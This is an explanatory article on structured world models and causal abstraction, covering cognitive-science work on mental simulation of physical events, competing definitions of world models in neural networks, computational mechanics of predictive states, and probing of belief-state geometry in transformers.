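# Structured world models and causal abstraction: which compact state spaces capture physical dynamics

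## What a structured world model is

A structured world model is an internal representation of some part of the world, built of separate entities, properties, relations and causal mechanisms. It can be used to predict what will happen next and what would happen if somebody changed something. Cognitive scientists use the idea to explain how people foresee that a glass at the edge of a table may fall and break. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) use it to design machines that plan. They also hypothesise that neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on many numerical weights adjusted during training, may form such models even when trained only to predict the next video frame or the next word.

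Good prediction alone does not show that a system has a structured world model. A tide table compiled from old harbour records gives the hour of high water without representing the Moon. It relies on surface statistics, which are regularities among observations that support prediction in familiar cases but do not represent what produces those observations. The table therefore cannot be used to work out how a new sea wall would change the tide.

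### From Craik to the current definition

In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that an organism might carry in its head a "small-scale model" of external reality and of its own possible actions. *Modeling learner-controlled mental model learning processes by a second-order adaptive network model* (Bhalwankar and Treur, 2021) quotes a passage from his book saying that, with such a model, the organism could try out alternatives, pick the best and react to situations before they arose. For Craik, the model had to be a physical mechanism that "works in the same way as the process it parallels".

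Five years later the American psychologist Edward Tolman wrote about "cognitive maps" in rats. In his best-known experiment, rats learned to cross a round table and follow an alley that led, after some turns, to food. The experimenters then blocked the alley and opened a fan of new paths. According to Public Radio East's *Of Rats and Men* (2013), the rats took the path that pointed toward the food, as they should if they had a map, rather than one close to the old alley, as a trained habit alone would predict.

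Textbooks simplify the evidence for cognitive maps. A lamp shone along the last stretch of the training route, and a rat that could still see it during the test could have headed the right way without a map. A Korean review, *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps*, criticizes textbooks for leaving out the follow-up studies, whose results are less simple, and notes that some researchers want to abandon the concept. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that Tolman meant the maps as metaphors in a quarrel among behaviourists, not as a theory of representations in the animal's head. Tolman hardly mentioned them again in the remaining twelve years of his career. On Delmore's reading, the idea of the cognitive map as a real inner representation dates from the 1970s.

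Philip Johnson-Laird's theory of mental models, from the 1980s, states explicitly what Tolman left vague, that a mental model preserves the structure of what it represents (Andonovski 2022, *Episodic representation*). Three circles in a row can stand for the White House, the Old Post Office and the Capitol, because the middle circle lies between the others as the Post Office lies between the other two buildings. Someone going from the White House to the Capitol can tell from the row which building they will pass. The relation among the parts of the model need not be spatial, as long as it has the same pattern. Because almost anything resembles almost anything else in some respect, the theory counts a resemblance only if the system uses it for some task. Mental models also leave out detail, and some unfold step by step, as the events they represent do.

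Much of this survives in the work of a psychologist and a philosopher at Yale, Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, who took the idea to language models, the networks behind chatbots. The version they published in 2024 defines world models as "structure-preserving, behaviorally efficacious" representations of the entities, relations and processes in the real world, in a sentence that the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell quotes in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*. "Behaviorally efficacious" is close to Johnson-Laird's condition about use: the representation has to help its owner do something. "Structure-preserving" has a mathematical meaning. The mapping from world to model is a homomorphism, which may discard detail but keeps the relations among whatever remains. For a process in time this gives a test. Let the real process run for a second and then write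 down its condition in the model's terms, or write down its condition first and let the model run for a second. The two routes should end in the same place. (Causal abstraction extends the same demand to interventions.)

### A pendulum on film

Suppose a fixed camera films a pendulum at 64 by 64 pixels. Each frame is a list of 4,096 brightness values, and these are the observations, the data a learner receives at a given moment. If the string keeps its length, the bob stays in one plane and air resistance is negligible, two numbers determine the pendulum's future motion. They are the angle θ between the string and the vertical, and the angular velocity ω, the rate at which θ changes. Together they form a state, a set of variables that, once known, makes the rest of the past irrelevant to predicting the future.

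A single frame of a pendulum shows only its angle. If the string is one metre long and the bob is released from rest at 20 degrees, the bob passes the lowest point at about 1.09 radians per second, moving either left or right. A sharp picture taken at that instant looks the same in both cases, so a forecaster can't tell from it which way the bob will move next. A second frame shows the direction and the speed. At 25 frames a second, the bob moves about 2.5 degrees between frames near the bottom, and dividing the change in angle by the time between frames gives the angular velocity, including its sign.

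The dynamics are the rule that takes one state to the next. Write g for the strength of gravity, L for the length of the string and Δt for a short time step. Then, approximately:

θ(next) = θ + ω · Δt

ω(next) = ω − (g/L) · sin θ · Δt

The bob's colour and mass do not appear in the rule, so a model can ignore both. Gravity is part of the rule but is a latent variable, meaning that it affects the observations without being observed directly. Angular velocity is also latent when each observation is a single frame.

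Going from 4,096 numbers to two is compression, and Yildirim and Paul see a link between compression and prediction. A low-dimensional state space that separates the ways a domain can vary, and records how these depend on each other, can both compress the data and help predict it. They caution that the same data can be compressed in many ways. An ordinary video file of the pendulum is much smaller than the raw frames, but it stores changes between image patches, and nothing in it corresponds to an angle.

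Prediction from observation also differs from prediction under intervention, which means setting a variable to a value from outside rather than observing it take that value. In films of a freely swinging pendulum, angular velocity is zero only when the bob is at the top of its swing, about to come back. A learner could store this regularity and predict such films well. But if someone stops the bob with a finger at the lowest point and then removes the finger, angular velocity is zero and the bob stays where it is, while the stored regularity implies a return swing. The two equations give the right answer, because neither θ nor ω changes when both are zero.

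They do so because they form a structural causal model, a set of variables in which an equation determines each one from its direct causes and noise. The third and last equation sets the frame equal to an image of the pendulum at angle θ plus camera noise. Each equation runs from causes to effect, whereas a correlation between angle and pixels has no direction. An intervention on a variable replaces its equation with the chosen value and leaves the other equations unchanged. Painting out the bob in a frame therefore doesn't affect the pendulum, but stopping the bob changes every later frame.

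### What "structured" adds

The pair of equations is a world model, but not a very structured one. A structured model would represent the pivot, string and bob as separate entities connected by a relation, "hangs from". It would also have separate mechanisms for gravity, which pulls on the bob, and for the string, which keeps the bob at a fixed distance from the pivot while taut. Each of these parts could be changed or removed without changing the rest.

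Such models should also show role-filler independence, which means that a relation keeps its meaning whatever objects it relates. "Hangs from" should mean the same thing for a bob on a string and a lamp on a cord. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, explain the property with "north of". If Chicago is north of Ali and Ali turns around, Chicago is still north of Ali, and the same is true if we replace Chicago with a painting. Anyone with the right model of compass directions should find both versions equally easy.

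People do not quite show role-filler independence. Studdiford and Lupyan had 142 participants choose between two completions for problems of this kind, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Accuracy was 64% when the landmark was something distant, such as a city, and 58% when it was a nearby object. That gap is small, and the confidence intervals overlap slightly. For "in front of", the figures were 75% and 67%. Studdiford and Lupyan favour the view that people match whole patterns, including their content, though they grant that people might have an abstract competence that shows only in some cases. Role-filler independence is thus a property of an ideal kind of model, and whether people have such models is an empirical question.

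Yildirim and Paul asked GPT-4, OpenAI's leading language model in 2023, whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball, and it chose the ball on the box in all ten tries. When they wrote "sphere" and "cube" instead, it chose the cube on the sphere in eight of ten tries, although the physics was the same. They suggest that the model may have compared the plausibility of phrases, which works for common wordings but less well for rare ones. Ten tries per wording on one old model are little evidence about language models in general, but the example illustrates a failure of role-filler independence.

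The difference matters most for new questions. For example, a learner that has seen only intact pendulums might have to predict what the bob does when someone cuts the string.

A lookup table that maps each observed pair of pendulum frames to the frame that came next has no entry for a cut string. Its nearest entry is an ordinary swing, so it predicts that the bob will keep curving upwards as if the string were intact. A web of word associations can correctly produce "the bob falls", because "cut", "string" and "fall" often occur together in text. But it can't predict the path of the fall, which depends on when the string is cut, because the association is the same at every moment of the swing.

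With a structured model, we can work out the answer in a few lines by deleting the string's mechanism and keeping gravity and the bob's velocity at the cut. If the string is cut at either end of the swing, the velocity is zero and the bob drops straight down. If it is cut at the lowest point, the bob is moving sideways at about 1.09 metres per second. With the floor a metre below, the fall takes about 0.45 seconds and the bob lands roughly half a metre further along.

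The compact pair of equations fails this question as badly as the table does, because it assumes the string is intact and predicts that the bob will swing forever. A free bob in a plane needs four numbers, two for position and two for velocity. The smallest state that predicts a system in its usual condition can therefore be the wrong one after a change. A model that represents the mechanisms separately can still make the prediction. *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines* (2025) makes a similar distinction for tests of AI systems, recommending games with structured novelty rather than unseen instances or altered settings of a familiar game. Cutting the string is a change of structure, whereas lengthening it slightly would only alter a setting.

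### Two definitions that disagree

Whether a given neural network contains a world model depends on what counts as one, and the term has no agreed definition. The most exact proposal comes from Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* They start from a world W and an observation function α, such as a camera, that turns the world into input data X. The network computes an output Y from X in two stages: a function f₁ takes X to the internal activity Z, and f₂ takes Z to Y. The activity contains a world model M if there are two functions, φ₁ from W to M and g from Z to M, such that

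φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α

Describing the world directly gives the same result as filming it, running the first stage of the network on the film, and reading the activity with g. Both φ₁ and g must come from classes of simple functions fixed in advance. Otherwise any activity would qualify, given a complicated enough way of reading it. Usually g is linear (a weighted sum), which makes it a probe, a small separate model trained to read a quantity from a network's activity. In practice, an approximate match has to be enough.

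Readability by itself is weak evidence, so Li and colleagues add further conditions. They count a world model as *learned* only if no equally simple function could read it directly from the input. In a film of a pendulum, for example, each pixel's brightness can be weighted by the pixel's angle as seen from the pivot. If the bob is small and bright on a black background, the sum of these weighted values is proportional to the bob's angle, and the difference between the sums for two successive frames is proportional to its angular velocity. Both variables are therefore linear functions of the raw film, so finding them inside a network with a linear probe does not show that the network learned anything. Li and colleagues make a more general point with a theorem by the mathematician Floris Takens. For a smooth system with n dimensions, under mild conditions, 2n + 1 successive readings of a single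 quantity contain a distorted but faithful copy of the dynamics, so five readings are enough for the pendulum, which has two dimensions.

A world model is *emergent*, in their sense, only if no simple function could compute it from the output either. If a network's task is to report a pendulum's angle, finding the angle inside the network is no surprise. If the network predicts the next frame instead, finding the pendulum's energy, which determines how high the bob will climb, would be more informative than finding the angle. The energy depends on the square of the angular velocity, so it is not a weighted sum of the pixels in two frames, and it cannot be computed from a single predicted frame.

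The last condition is *causal*, meaning that the network's output must depend on M. Otherwise, a network might hold a readable model in one part of its activity and compute its output from another part. The strong version of the condition requires M to determine the output completely. The weaker version requires M to determine only some aspect of the output, which researchers can test by changing the activity and observing how the output changes.

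The definition does not require the network to simulate anything. Li and colleagues deliberately leave out the effects of actions to keep the criteria minimal. Mitchell's definition is more demanding. She describes world models as "compressed, simulatable models of how aspects of the world work", which capture causal structure and can yield predictions. She borrows a scale from Jacob Andreas of MIT that ranks models by the questions they can help answer. A lookup table of memorised answers ranks lowest. Next is a map of the solar system, which shows which planet is closest to the Sun but not where the planets will be tomorrow. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, can show their future positions. It can't show what would happen to the Earth's orbit if the Sun were five per cent heavier, because that requires a simulator that includes the forces.

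In 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews and found a single neuron whose activity tracked the sentiment of the review. When they fixed it at zero, the network wrote negative text, and when they fixed it at one, it wrote positive text. Li and colleagues use the neuron as a worked example of their definition, with the writer's sentiment as M, and the experiment shows the causal effect that the definition requires. But the neuron falls well short of Mitchell's standard. It is compressed, but it can't be run forward, and it contains nothing about what makes reviewers unhappy.

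A hand-written simulator of the pendulum, by contrast, satisfies Mitchell's definition, since it is compressed and causal and can be run forward for any length of time. But its input already consists of the angle and the angular velocity, so by Li and colleagues' definition the model is not learned. Engineers who build planning systems use "world model" in a third sense. The survey *Sensor-Driven World Models for Embodied Intelligence* defines it as a learnable component with which an agent can simulate its environment and predict the consequences of its actions. The standard example is the system in David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2018 paper "World Models". Li and colleagues point out that a network of that kind need not contain a world model in their sense.

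## How people predict physical events

Craik's proposal that people carry a small-scale model of the world left open how such a model would run. Many psychologists now base their answer on the physics engines used in computer games. A physics engine is a program that stores the shape, position, speed and mass of each object in a scene and calculates how the objects move over short time steps, much as the two pendulum equations do for a single bob. According to the mental simulation hypothesis, people predict physical events in a similar way, by building a rough copy of the scene in their heads and running it forward to see what happens.

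### Block towers

Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013), in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, made this hypothesis precise enough to test. They showed 13 people 60 towers, each a haphazard stack of ten blocks, and had them answer "Will this tower fall?" on a scale from 1 to 7. Each person judged every tower six times.

The model they compared with these judgements starts from a noisy estimate of the scene. Because people can't judge exact depth from a flat picture, it shifts each block at random from its true position, typically by a fifth of the block's shorter side. It also adds a weak random force, about as strong as a light tap, to represent a breeze or a vibration. An ordinary physics engine then simulates the shifted tower under gravity, and the model records the share of blocks that fall. It repeats this with new random shifts and averages the results. If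 five runs bring down 0, 4, 5, 0 and 6 of the ten blocks, the model's output is 0.3.

Random shifts can topple a tower that would otherwise stand. If two blocks have the same width and the upper one sticks out by 40 per cent of that width, it stays up because its centre is still above the lower block. If each block is then shifted sideways at random, with a standard deviation of 20 per cent of the width, the overhang has a standard deviation of about 28 per cent of the width. In roughly 36 per cent of runs, the overhang exceeds half the width and the upper block falls. A tower of ten blocks has nine such joints, so one that only just stands will lose blocks in most runs.

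One of the 60 towers was of this kind. It stays standing under exact physics, but people judged it one of the most unstable in the set, and the noisy model predicted the same. Across all the towers, the model's predictions correlated at 0.92 with people's average judgements (1 would be a perfect match). Without the noise, the correlation dropped to 0.64. People agreed with exact physics only 66 per cent of the time.

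The figure of 0.92 slightly overstates the model's accuracy. Battaglia and colleagues chose the two noise settings to fit these same judgements, and averages can hide differences between people. The later experiments are better evidence because most of the settings stayed fixed. When ten new participants said which way a tower would fall, the model's direction was within 45 degrees of theirs for 89 per cent of the towers. Another experiment used blocks of two colours, one ten times as heavy as the other. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with people's judgements, against 0.63 for a version that ignored mass. In the last and hardest task, participants imagined a bump to a table holding red and yellow blocks, and said which colour would mostly end up on the floor. When they weren't told the direction of the bump, the correlation was 0.89, against 0.68 for a version of the model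 that ignored the obstacles fixed to the table's edges.

People might make these predictions without simulating anything, by having learned, for instance, that tall towers tend to fall. Battaglia and colleagues tested a model that predicts people's judgements from features such as the number, heights and positions of the blocks. It did worse than their simulation model in every experiment, even though they tailored its features to each one. This rules out the features they tried, but a richer set might do better.

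They also estimated how many simulations a person runs per judgement, assuming people do simulate. The same person gives somewhat different answers about the same tower on different occasions, and averaging over more simulations should make the answers steadier. The observed variation fitted three to seven simulations per judgement.

### Shortcuts from video games

*Mind Games* (Ullman, Spelke and colleagues, 2017) takes the comparison with games further. A game engine has to predict an event before it would happen, using limited hardware, and the result only has to look right for a second or two. The brain has similar constraints, so it may use the same shortcuts.

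The first of these shortcuts is the choice of state. A game engine divides a scene into a few objects, each with its own position, mass, friction and other properties. A complete simulation of billiard balls would track something like 10²⁶ particles, while many neural networks treat the whole scene as one long list of numbers. The engine also saves work when detecting collisions, often by checking whether simple boxes drawn around the objects overlap rather than using their exact shapes. It puts objects at rest "to sleep", meaning it stops updating them until something hits them. Walls and floors don't move, so it never recalculates their positions.

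Ullman and colleagues find signs of these shortcuts in infants. Until they are about a year old, infants expect an L-shaped object to stay on a ledge even when its centre of mass is beyond the edge. An engine that replaced the L with a box would make the same mistake, because the centre of the box can be over the ledge when the centre of the L is not. In another experiment, ten-month-olds watched a duck go behind a screen and a truck come out, and did not expect the duck to still be behind the screen. This would make sense if the infants represented both toys as roughly the same crude body, because they would then see one object go behind the screen and come out again.

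These parallels are suggestive, but Ullman and colleagues found them in results that others had already explained. In an older account of the ledge experiments, infants learn rules of thumb, such as "if less than half of the base is in contact, it falls", and refine them with age. Ullman and colleagues also list findings a mental engine does not explain. People find wheels and other spinning objects hard to simulate. They can judge fairly well whether a hidden attractor would account for an object's path, but only after someone has suggested the attractor.

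### What people leave out

A game engine needs an exact size, location, mass and friction for each object it moves. In *Constructing causal stories*, Shin, Hu and colleagues (2026) doubt that people store that much, citing two earlier studies. Ho and colleagues (2022) had people plan routes through a maze and later recall where the obstacles had been. People had better memory for the obstacles that had affected their route. Balaban and Ullman (2025) studied the limits on people's capacity to imagine moving objects. In Shin and colleagues' summary, people often imagine simultaneous events one after another.

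That second finding is a problem for the block-tower model, which moves all ten blocks at every step. People may follow only a few blocks and still give much the same answer, so the model's good match with average judgements does not show that anyone pictured all ten falling together.

Shin and colleagues asked how people decide what information to keep. Their first experiment, with 482 participants, used a machine that lights up when somebody puts the right kind of object on it. For one participant, the right objects might be cubes of any colour. After 16 rounds of predicting whether the machine was on, participants unexpectedly had to pick the object they had just seen from four pictures. About 45 per cent chose correctly, while 30 per cent chose an object with the right shape and the wrong colour. Among participants who had seen only two rounds, too few to learn the rule, 75 per cent chose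 correctly if the last object had lit the machine and 57 per cent if it had not. Learning the rule had apparently made people worse at remembering what they saw. Some of this effect may be interference, since after 16 rounds a person may be recalling an earlier object. In one of the two 16-round versions of the experiment, the difference between the two kinds of error narrowly missed statistical significance.

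In the second experiment, a cube slid down a ramp and stopped at one of four evenly spaced positions. The colours of the cube and the ramp indicated their friction, and both affected where the cube stopped. But participants had to predict only whether the cube would cross a finish line between the second and third positions, and they needed just one of the two colours to do this. When Shin and colleagues then asked for the exact position, participants usually got the side of the line right but often got the position wrong. If the cube had stopped next to the line and they misplaced it by one position, they still placed it on the correct side an estimated 90 per cent of the time.

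Another group watched essentially the same clips with the finish line moved one place further along, so that both colours mattered. If a cube had stopped at the second position, they were now more likely to misplace it at the third than at the first, because the second and third were now on the same side of the line. People remembered the same motion differently depending on which question they had been answering. This matters for the search for a compact state because it means that people have no single coarse description of a sliding cube, but keep the distinctions their current task needs.

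This does not yet show that people keep a causal model. Someone who had merely linked "red cube" with "crosses the line" would make the same errors. The third experiment, with 239 participants, was designed to distinguish the two possibilities. This time participants saw only still pictures, one from before the cube moved and one from after. The ramp sloped down towards the finish line for half of them and the opposite way for the other half, but the cube ended up on the finish-line side in both cases.

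This second group saw cubes move uphill, which could mean that somebody had pushed them or that the ramp itself threw them upwards. Shin and colleagues then turned the ramp round and asked where the cubes would go. A person pushing towards the finish line would send them to the same side as before, whereas a ramp that throws cubes upwards would now send them to the other side. Of the 119 participants in this group, 45 answered throughout as if the ramp threw the cubes and 27 as if somebody pushed them. Seven answered as if the cubes simply slid, and 40 followed none of these patterns consistently. In the group with the ordinary ramp, 95 of 120 answered as if the cubes slid.

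A model that only links visible features before the event to visible features afterwards predicts that turning the ramp round will mirror the earlier answers in both groups. The answers were mirrored in the group that saw the ordinary ramp but not in the group that saw the uphill one. Shin and colleagues' causal model captures this difference by giving each explanation a probability, starting with 96 per cent for plain sliding, and updating it on the evidence. The two models fit the full set of answers almost equally well, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.96, although the causal model has seven adjustable parameters and the other has sixteen. The main evidence for causal models is therefore the asymmetry in the uphill group's answers.

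The causal model represents the level of detail of a variable by how much noise it adds to that variable. It adds little noise to the friction that determined whether the cube crossed the line and a lot to the friction that did not. This describes how finely people represent a variable, but Shin and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't explain how people choose which variables to include. They supplied the variables and the three stories themselves.

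### The case against a general simulator

In *Physics Engines as Cognitive Models of Intuitive Physical Reasoning*, Davis, Marcus and colleagues (2021) accept that people sometimes simulate, but argue that simulation is at most a small part of physical reasoning. They consider the simulation theory too weak, because people can reason about many situations that simulators handle badly or not at all, and also too strong, because people make large systematic errors that a Newtonian simulator would not make.

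Davis and colleagues give cutting as an example of something physics engines handle poorly. An ordinary household has about a dozen kinds of cutting tool, from scissors to a lawn mower, and most people know what each is for and what would happen if they used the wrong one. Programmers have no general simulator for cutting. Ready-made engines work in narrow settings, and building anything more ambitious takes experts days or months. Davis and colleagues complain that psychologists have mostly studied the narrow settings, such as blocks and balls, where engines do well. The complaint has some merit for the tower experiments, in which a physics engine both determined whether each tower "really" fell and, with noise added, served as the model of the mind.

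The best example of systematic errors is the pendulum with a cut string. Davis and colleagues describe experiments by Smith, Battaglia and Vul (2018) in which people drew the path of a pendulum bob after its string was cut in mid-swing. People did very badly, often drawing paths that did not have even roughly the right shape. But they were much more accurate when they had to place a bucket to catch the bob. The physics is identical in the two tasks, so if people used the same mental simulation for both, they should do about equally well. Davis and colleagues say that errors in physical reasoning often vary with the task in this way, and infer that people use a variety of task-dependent mechanisms.

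Other experiments suggest that people use more than one method. Schwartz and Black (1996) showed people two gears and asked whether a knob on one would meet a groove on the other as they turned. People who pictured the gears turning took longer when the angle was larger, as expected if they were simulating the motion. People who compared distances along the rims took about the same time for any angle. Schwartz (1999) asked whether a narrow glass or a wide one, filled to the same height, has to tilt further before it pours. The correct answer is the narrow glass, but 19 of the 20 people who answered without imagining the glasses were wrong. Those who imagined tilting them did much better, so simulation gave people knowledge they could not otherwise access.

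Defenders of simulation reply that the mental simulator is limited and that its limits predict people's errors. Bass and colleagues argued in 2022 that people simulate only part of a scene, and that this explains fallacies in physical reasoning. According to *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics*, simplified simulations can reproduce people's patterns of error, though sufficiently general rules might do as well. The two camps' views also overlap. Battaglia and colleagues, who defend simulation, found that people may fall back on rules of thumb when a simulation would need too much time and precision. *Modeling human intuitions about liquid flow with particle-based simulation* leaves open whether people switch to qualitative reasoning when simulating becomes too demanding.

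Partial simulation is a reasonable idea, but it can become too easy to defend if theorists decide after the fact what the simulator left out, because some omission will fit almost any error. A fair test would specify the omissions in advance. Memory errors like those in the ramp experiments could show which objects or properties a person ignores. A simulation that leaves out the same objects or properties would then predict that person's mistakes on a new question about the same scene. If the mistakes changed with the form of the question, as they did for the pendulum, then rules or other special methods would explain them better.

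Response times can also help distinguish simulation from the use of rules. A simulation takes longer when more has to happen before the outcome, while a rule about the layout can give the answer immediately. In another experiment that Davis and colleagues describe, people watched a ball bounce around a table and kept guessing which of two targets it would reach first. Their guesses mostly matched a noisy simulation. But when obstacles made it impossible for the ball to reach one target before the other, people knew the answer much earlier than the simulation predicted.

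The results so far are mixed. The same noise settings worked for both "Will it fall?" and "Which way?", as expected from a single simulator, but the pendulum drawings and the early answers do not fit that explanation. Most likely, people can simulate a few objects for a short time and use other methods when these are easier or when simulation fails.

### Everyday events in words

Studdiford and Lupyan raise a similar doubt about events that people only read about. They used compass problems to show that people reason better about Chicago than about a painting. Their full test had 433 problems in 11 categories. Each of the 142 participants answered 55 of them, and mean accuracy was 0.71.

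Small changes in content had large effects on people's answers. If soup is on the stove and Ali turns on the stove, people reliably answer that the soup gets warmer. If the soup is on the table instead, the right answer is "colder", but people often get this wrong. In the table version, 79 per cent answered correctly when the item was coffee, but fewer than 1 per cent did when it was stew. Anyone who represented where the pot was and where the heat came from would treat coffee and stew alike, so most participants presumably answered from what usually happens to stew when somebody turns on a stove.

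Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the errors. In Studdiford and Lupyan's study, a second group retried the problems they had got wrong later in the same session (the paper lists the group's size as 70 in one place and 49 in another). Accuracy on the two attempts had a correlation of 0.60, and people wrote justifications for their wrong answers.

The 46 language models in the study did poorly on many of the same problems. The closest match to people was gemma-4-12b, a small model from Google. Across the categories, its preference for the right answer correlated with human accuracy at 0.89, though its own accuracy was only 0.61. Two stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, had accuracies of 0.90 and 0.87. They were more accurate than people but matched them less closely, mainly because they avoided mistakes that people made.

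Researchers can change a model's internal activity, which they could not do with the participants. Studdiford and Lupyan did this with attention heads (which they also call neurons), components that carry information between the words of a prompt. They ran the model on "The painting is North of Ali" and replaced one head's activity with its activity from another sentence. The other sentence had either a different relation ("The painting is South of Ali"), which changes the right answer, or only different content ("The mountain is North of Ali"), which does not. A head counts as structure-sensitive if the first kind of replacement affects the model's answer more, and as content-sensitive if the second does.

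The models had both content-sensitive and structure-sensitive heads. Studdiford and Lupyan then switched off growing numbers of heads by setting their output to zero. Switching off content-sensitive heads quickly made the model's answers less like people's. Switching off structure-sensitive heads had less effect than switching off heads at random. The same pattern appeared in the combined results for 15 models.

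Removing content-sensitive heads made the models' answers less like people's, which is direct evidence that the models' human-like answers depend on those heads. It is not evidence that the models lack structured representations, and Studdiford and Lupyan do not claim that it is. Some of the effect may arise because content-sensitive heads tend to be in earlier layers, so removing them may disturb more of the later processing. Removing them also lowered the models' accuracy.

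The evidence about people is only indirect, because it assumes that similar errors come from similar mechanisms. Two systems can make the same errors for different reasons, and a model trained on human writing may pick up human mistakes whatever caused them in people. The problems were also verbal, and someone who skims past the words "on the table" shows little about what they would predict when looking at a real pot. Studdiford and Lupyan add that people who get the painting problem wrong can step back and see their mistake. That would be hard to explain if people only ever matched patterns.

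## What a state must contain to predict the future

The experiments show which distinctions people keep, but not which ones a perfect forecaster would need. For the pendulum, two numbers were enough, and the equations of motion showed which two. Computational mechanics, a branch of statistical physics, provides a way to find the necessary distinctions from the statistics of the observations alone.

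### Pasts that give the same forecast

Take a source that produces one symbol after another. Two pasts are predictively equivalent if they give the same probability to every possible future, of any length:

P(future | past 1) = P(future | past 2)

A predictive state is a class of all the pasts that give the same forecast. A forecaster who knows the class needs no other information about the past. Fair coin tosses have a single predictive state, because every past gives the same forecast. A traffic light that steps through three colours has three predictive states, one for each colour.

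James Crutchfield and Karl Young introduced the construction in 1989. Ten years later Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, proved that no smaller memory predicts as well. They measure the size of a memory by its entropy, the average number of bits it takes to record which state the source is in. If p(s) is the share of time spent in state s,

C = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

For the predictive states, C is the "statistical complexity" of the source.

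To prove this, suppose an alternative memory lumps together pasts from two different predictive states. Its forecast is then an average of two different forecasts, which is more uncertain than the two typically are on their own. So a memory that predicts equally well can split predictive states but not mix them. The predictive state can therefore be worked out from that memory, so the memory takes at least as many bits. If it takes exactly as many, it is the same set of states under other names, apart from pasts that have probability zero.

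Predictive states are also easy to update. The current state and the next symbol determine the next state (*Taxonomy of Prediction*, 2025), so the forecaster never has to go back to older symbols. The theorems' assumptions include discrete symbols, statistics that stay the same over time and exact knowledge of the probabilities. Angles and speeds vary continuously, so they need further treatment.

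Researchers in computational mechanics call these classes "causal states", which is misleading. Shalizi and Crutchfield say they use causality in its weakest sense, Hume's, in which one kind of event regularly follows another. The states are defined without interventions, so a barometer reading can belong to the predictive state for the weather even though pushing the needle down will not bring a storm. Infinitely many hidden mechanisms can produce the same statistics, and they may respond differently to an intervention.

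### The even process

The standard example is a source of 0s and 1s in which the 1s always come in blocks of even length. It can produce 0110011110 but never 01110. Two states are enough to generate it. In state A, the source emits 0 or 1 with equal probability, staying in A after a 0 and moving to state B after a 1. In state B, it always emits 1 and returns to A. These are also the predictive states, because they give different probabilities for the next symbol.

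The source enters B only from A, on half of its steps there, so it spends half as much time in B as in A. The shares are therefore 2/3 and 1/3, and the memory is

C = −(2/3) log₂(2/3) − (1/3) log₂(1/3) ≈ 0.390 + 0.528 = 0.918 bits

Even a forecaster who knows the state cannot predict everything. In A the next symbol carries one bit of uncertainty and in B it carries none, which gives an average of

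h = (2/3) × 1 + (1/3) × 0 ≈ 0.667 bits a symbol

Someone who knew only that two-thirds of the symbols are 1s would face 0.918 bits of uncertainty per symbol, which equals the memory only by coincidence. Knowing the state reduces that uncertainty by about a quarter of a bit per symbol.

Two successive frames fixed the pendulum's state, but here no fixed number of past symbols is always enough. A forecaster who sees only the last ten symbols, all of them 1s, cannot tell which state the source is in. If the block of 1s began exactly ten symbols ago, the source is in A and the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If it began eleven symbols ago, the source is in B and the next symbol must be 1. Longer windows fail less often, since about 3 per cent of ten-symbol windows contain only 1s, compared with about 0.1 per cent of twenty-symbol windows, but a window of any length can fail. *Regularities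 Unseen, Randomness Observed* makes the same point with the infinite list of strings that never occur (010, 01110, 0111110 and so on). A rule based on a fixed number of past symbols can exclude only the shorter ones.

A window also wastes memory. Storing the last three symbols takes 2.58 bits on average and still leaves 0.77 bits of uncertainty about the next one. The two-state memory takes about a third as much space and predicts better, because it only has to record whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is odd or even.

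### Not knowing the state

A forecaster who arrives in the middle of a block of 1s doesn't know whether the source is in A or B, and works with a belief state, a probability distribution over the hidden states given the observations so far. Before any observations, the best belief is 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B. Suppose the first symbol is a 1. The chance that the source was in A and emitted it is 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, and the chance that it was in B and emitted it is 1/3 × 1 = 1/3. The source has then moved from A to B or from B to A, so the belief is one half for each. A second 1 returns it to 2/3 and 1/3. The belief keeps alternating between these two until a 0 arrives, after which the forecaster always knows the state.

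Not every source is so kind. *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed* describes one with three hidden states, here P, Q and R:

- From P, it emits 0 and either stays or moves to Q, with equal chance.
- From Q, it either emits 0 and stays or emits 1 and moves to R, with equal chance.
- From R, it emits 0 and moves to P or Q, with equal chance.

After a 1, the forecaster knows that the source is in R. Each 0 that follows leaves some doubt. By the same calculation as before, the probability that the source is in P is 1/2 after one 0, 1/3 after two, and 1/(k + 1) after k of them. The probability that the next symbol is a 1 rises from 1/4 to 1/3 to 3/8, without ever reaching 1/2. Every count of 0s gives a different forecast, so there are infinitely many predictive states, though the source has only three hidden ones. The hidden state takes 1.5 bits to store and the predictive state about 2.7,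 so predicting a source can require more memory than generating its output.

### Belief states inside transformers

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for beliefs of this kind inside neural networks. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to predict the next symbol from hidden sources they had chosen, so they could calculate the correct belief for every input string. They then fitted a linear probe to the network's residual stream, the list of numbers it passes from layer to layer at each position in the string.

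One of their sources, Mess3, has three hidden states and three symbols. A belief about the hidden state consists of three probabilities that add up to one, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. Each new symbol moves the point by a rule that maps the whole triangle to a smaller, distorted copy inside itself. Applying the rules for the three symbols repeatedly produces copies within copies, so the possible beliefs form a fractal. Shai and colleagues found a plane within the network's 64-dimensional activity on which the strings formed nearly the same fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training. It also appeared in the remaining data when they fitted the probe to only 20 per cent. When they shuffled the beliefs among the strings, the probe mapped everything to the middle of the triangle.

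This picture is weaker evidence than it seems. The probability of each next symbol is a weighted sum of the probabilities that the belief assigns to the hidden states. Since Mess3 has as many symbols as hidden states, the belief can usually be recovered from the next-symbol probabilities, which a network that predicts well must represent near its output anyway. Shai and colleagues found that beliefs were far apart in the network when their next-symbol probabilities were far apart.

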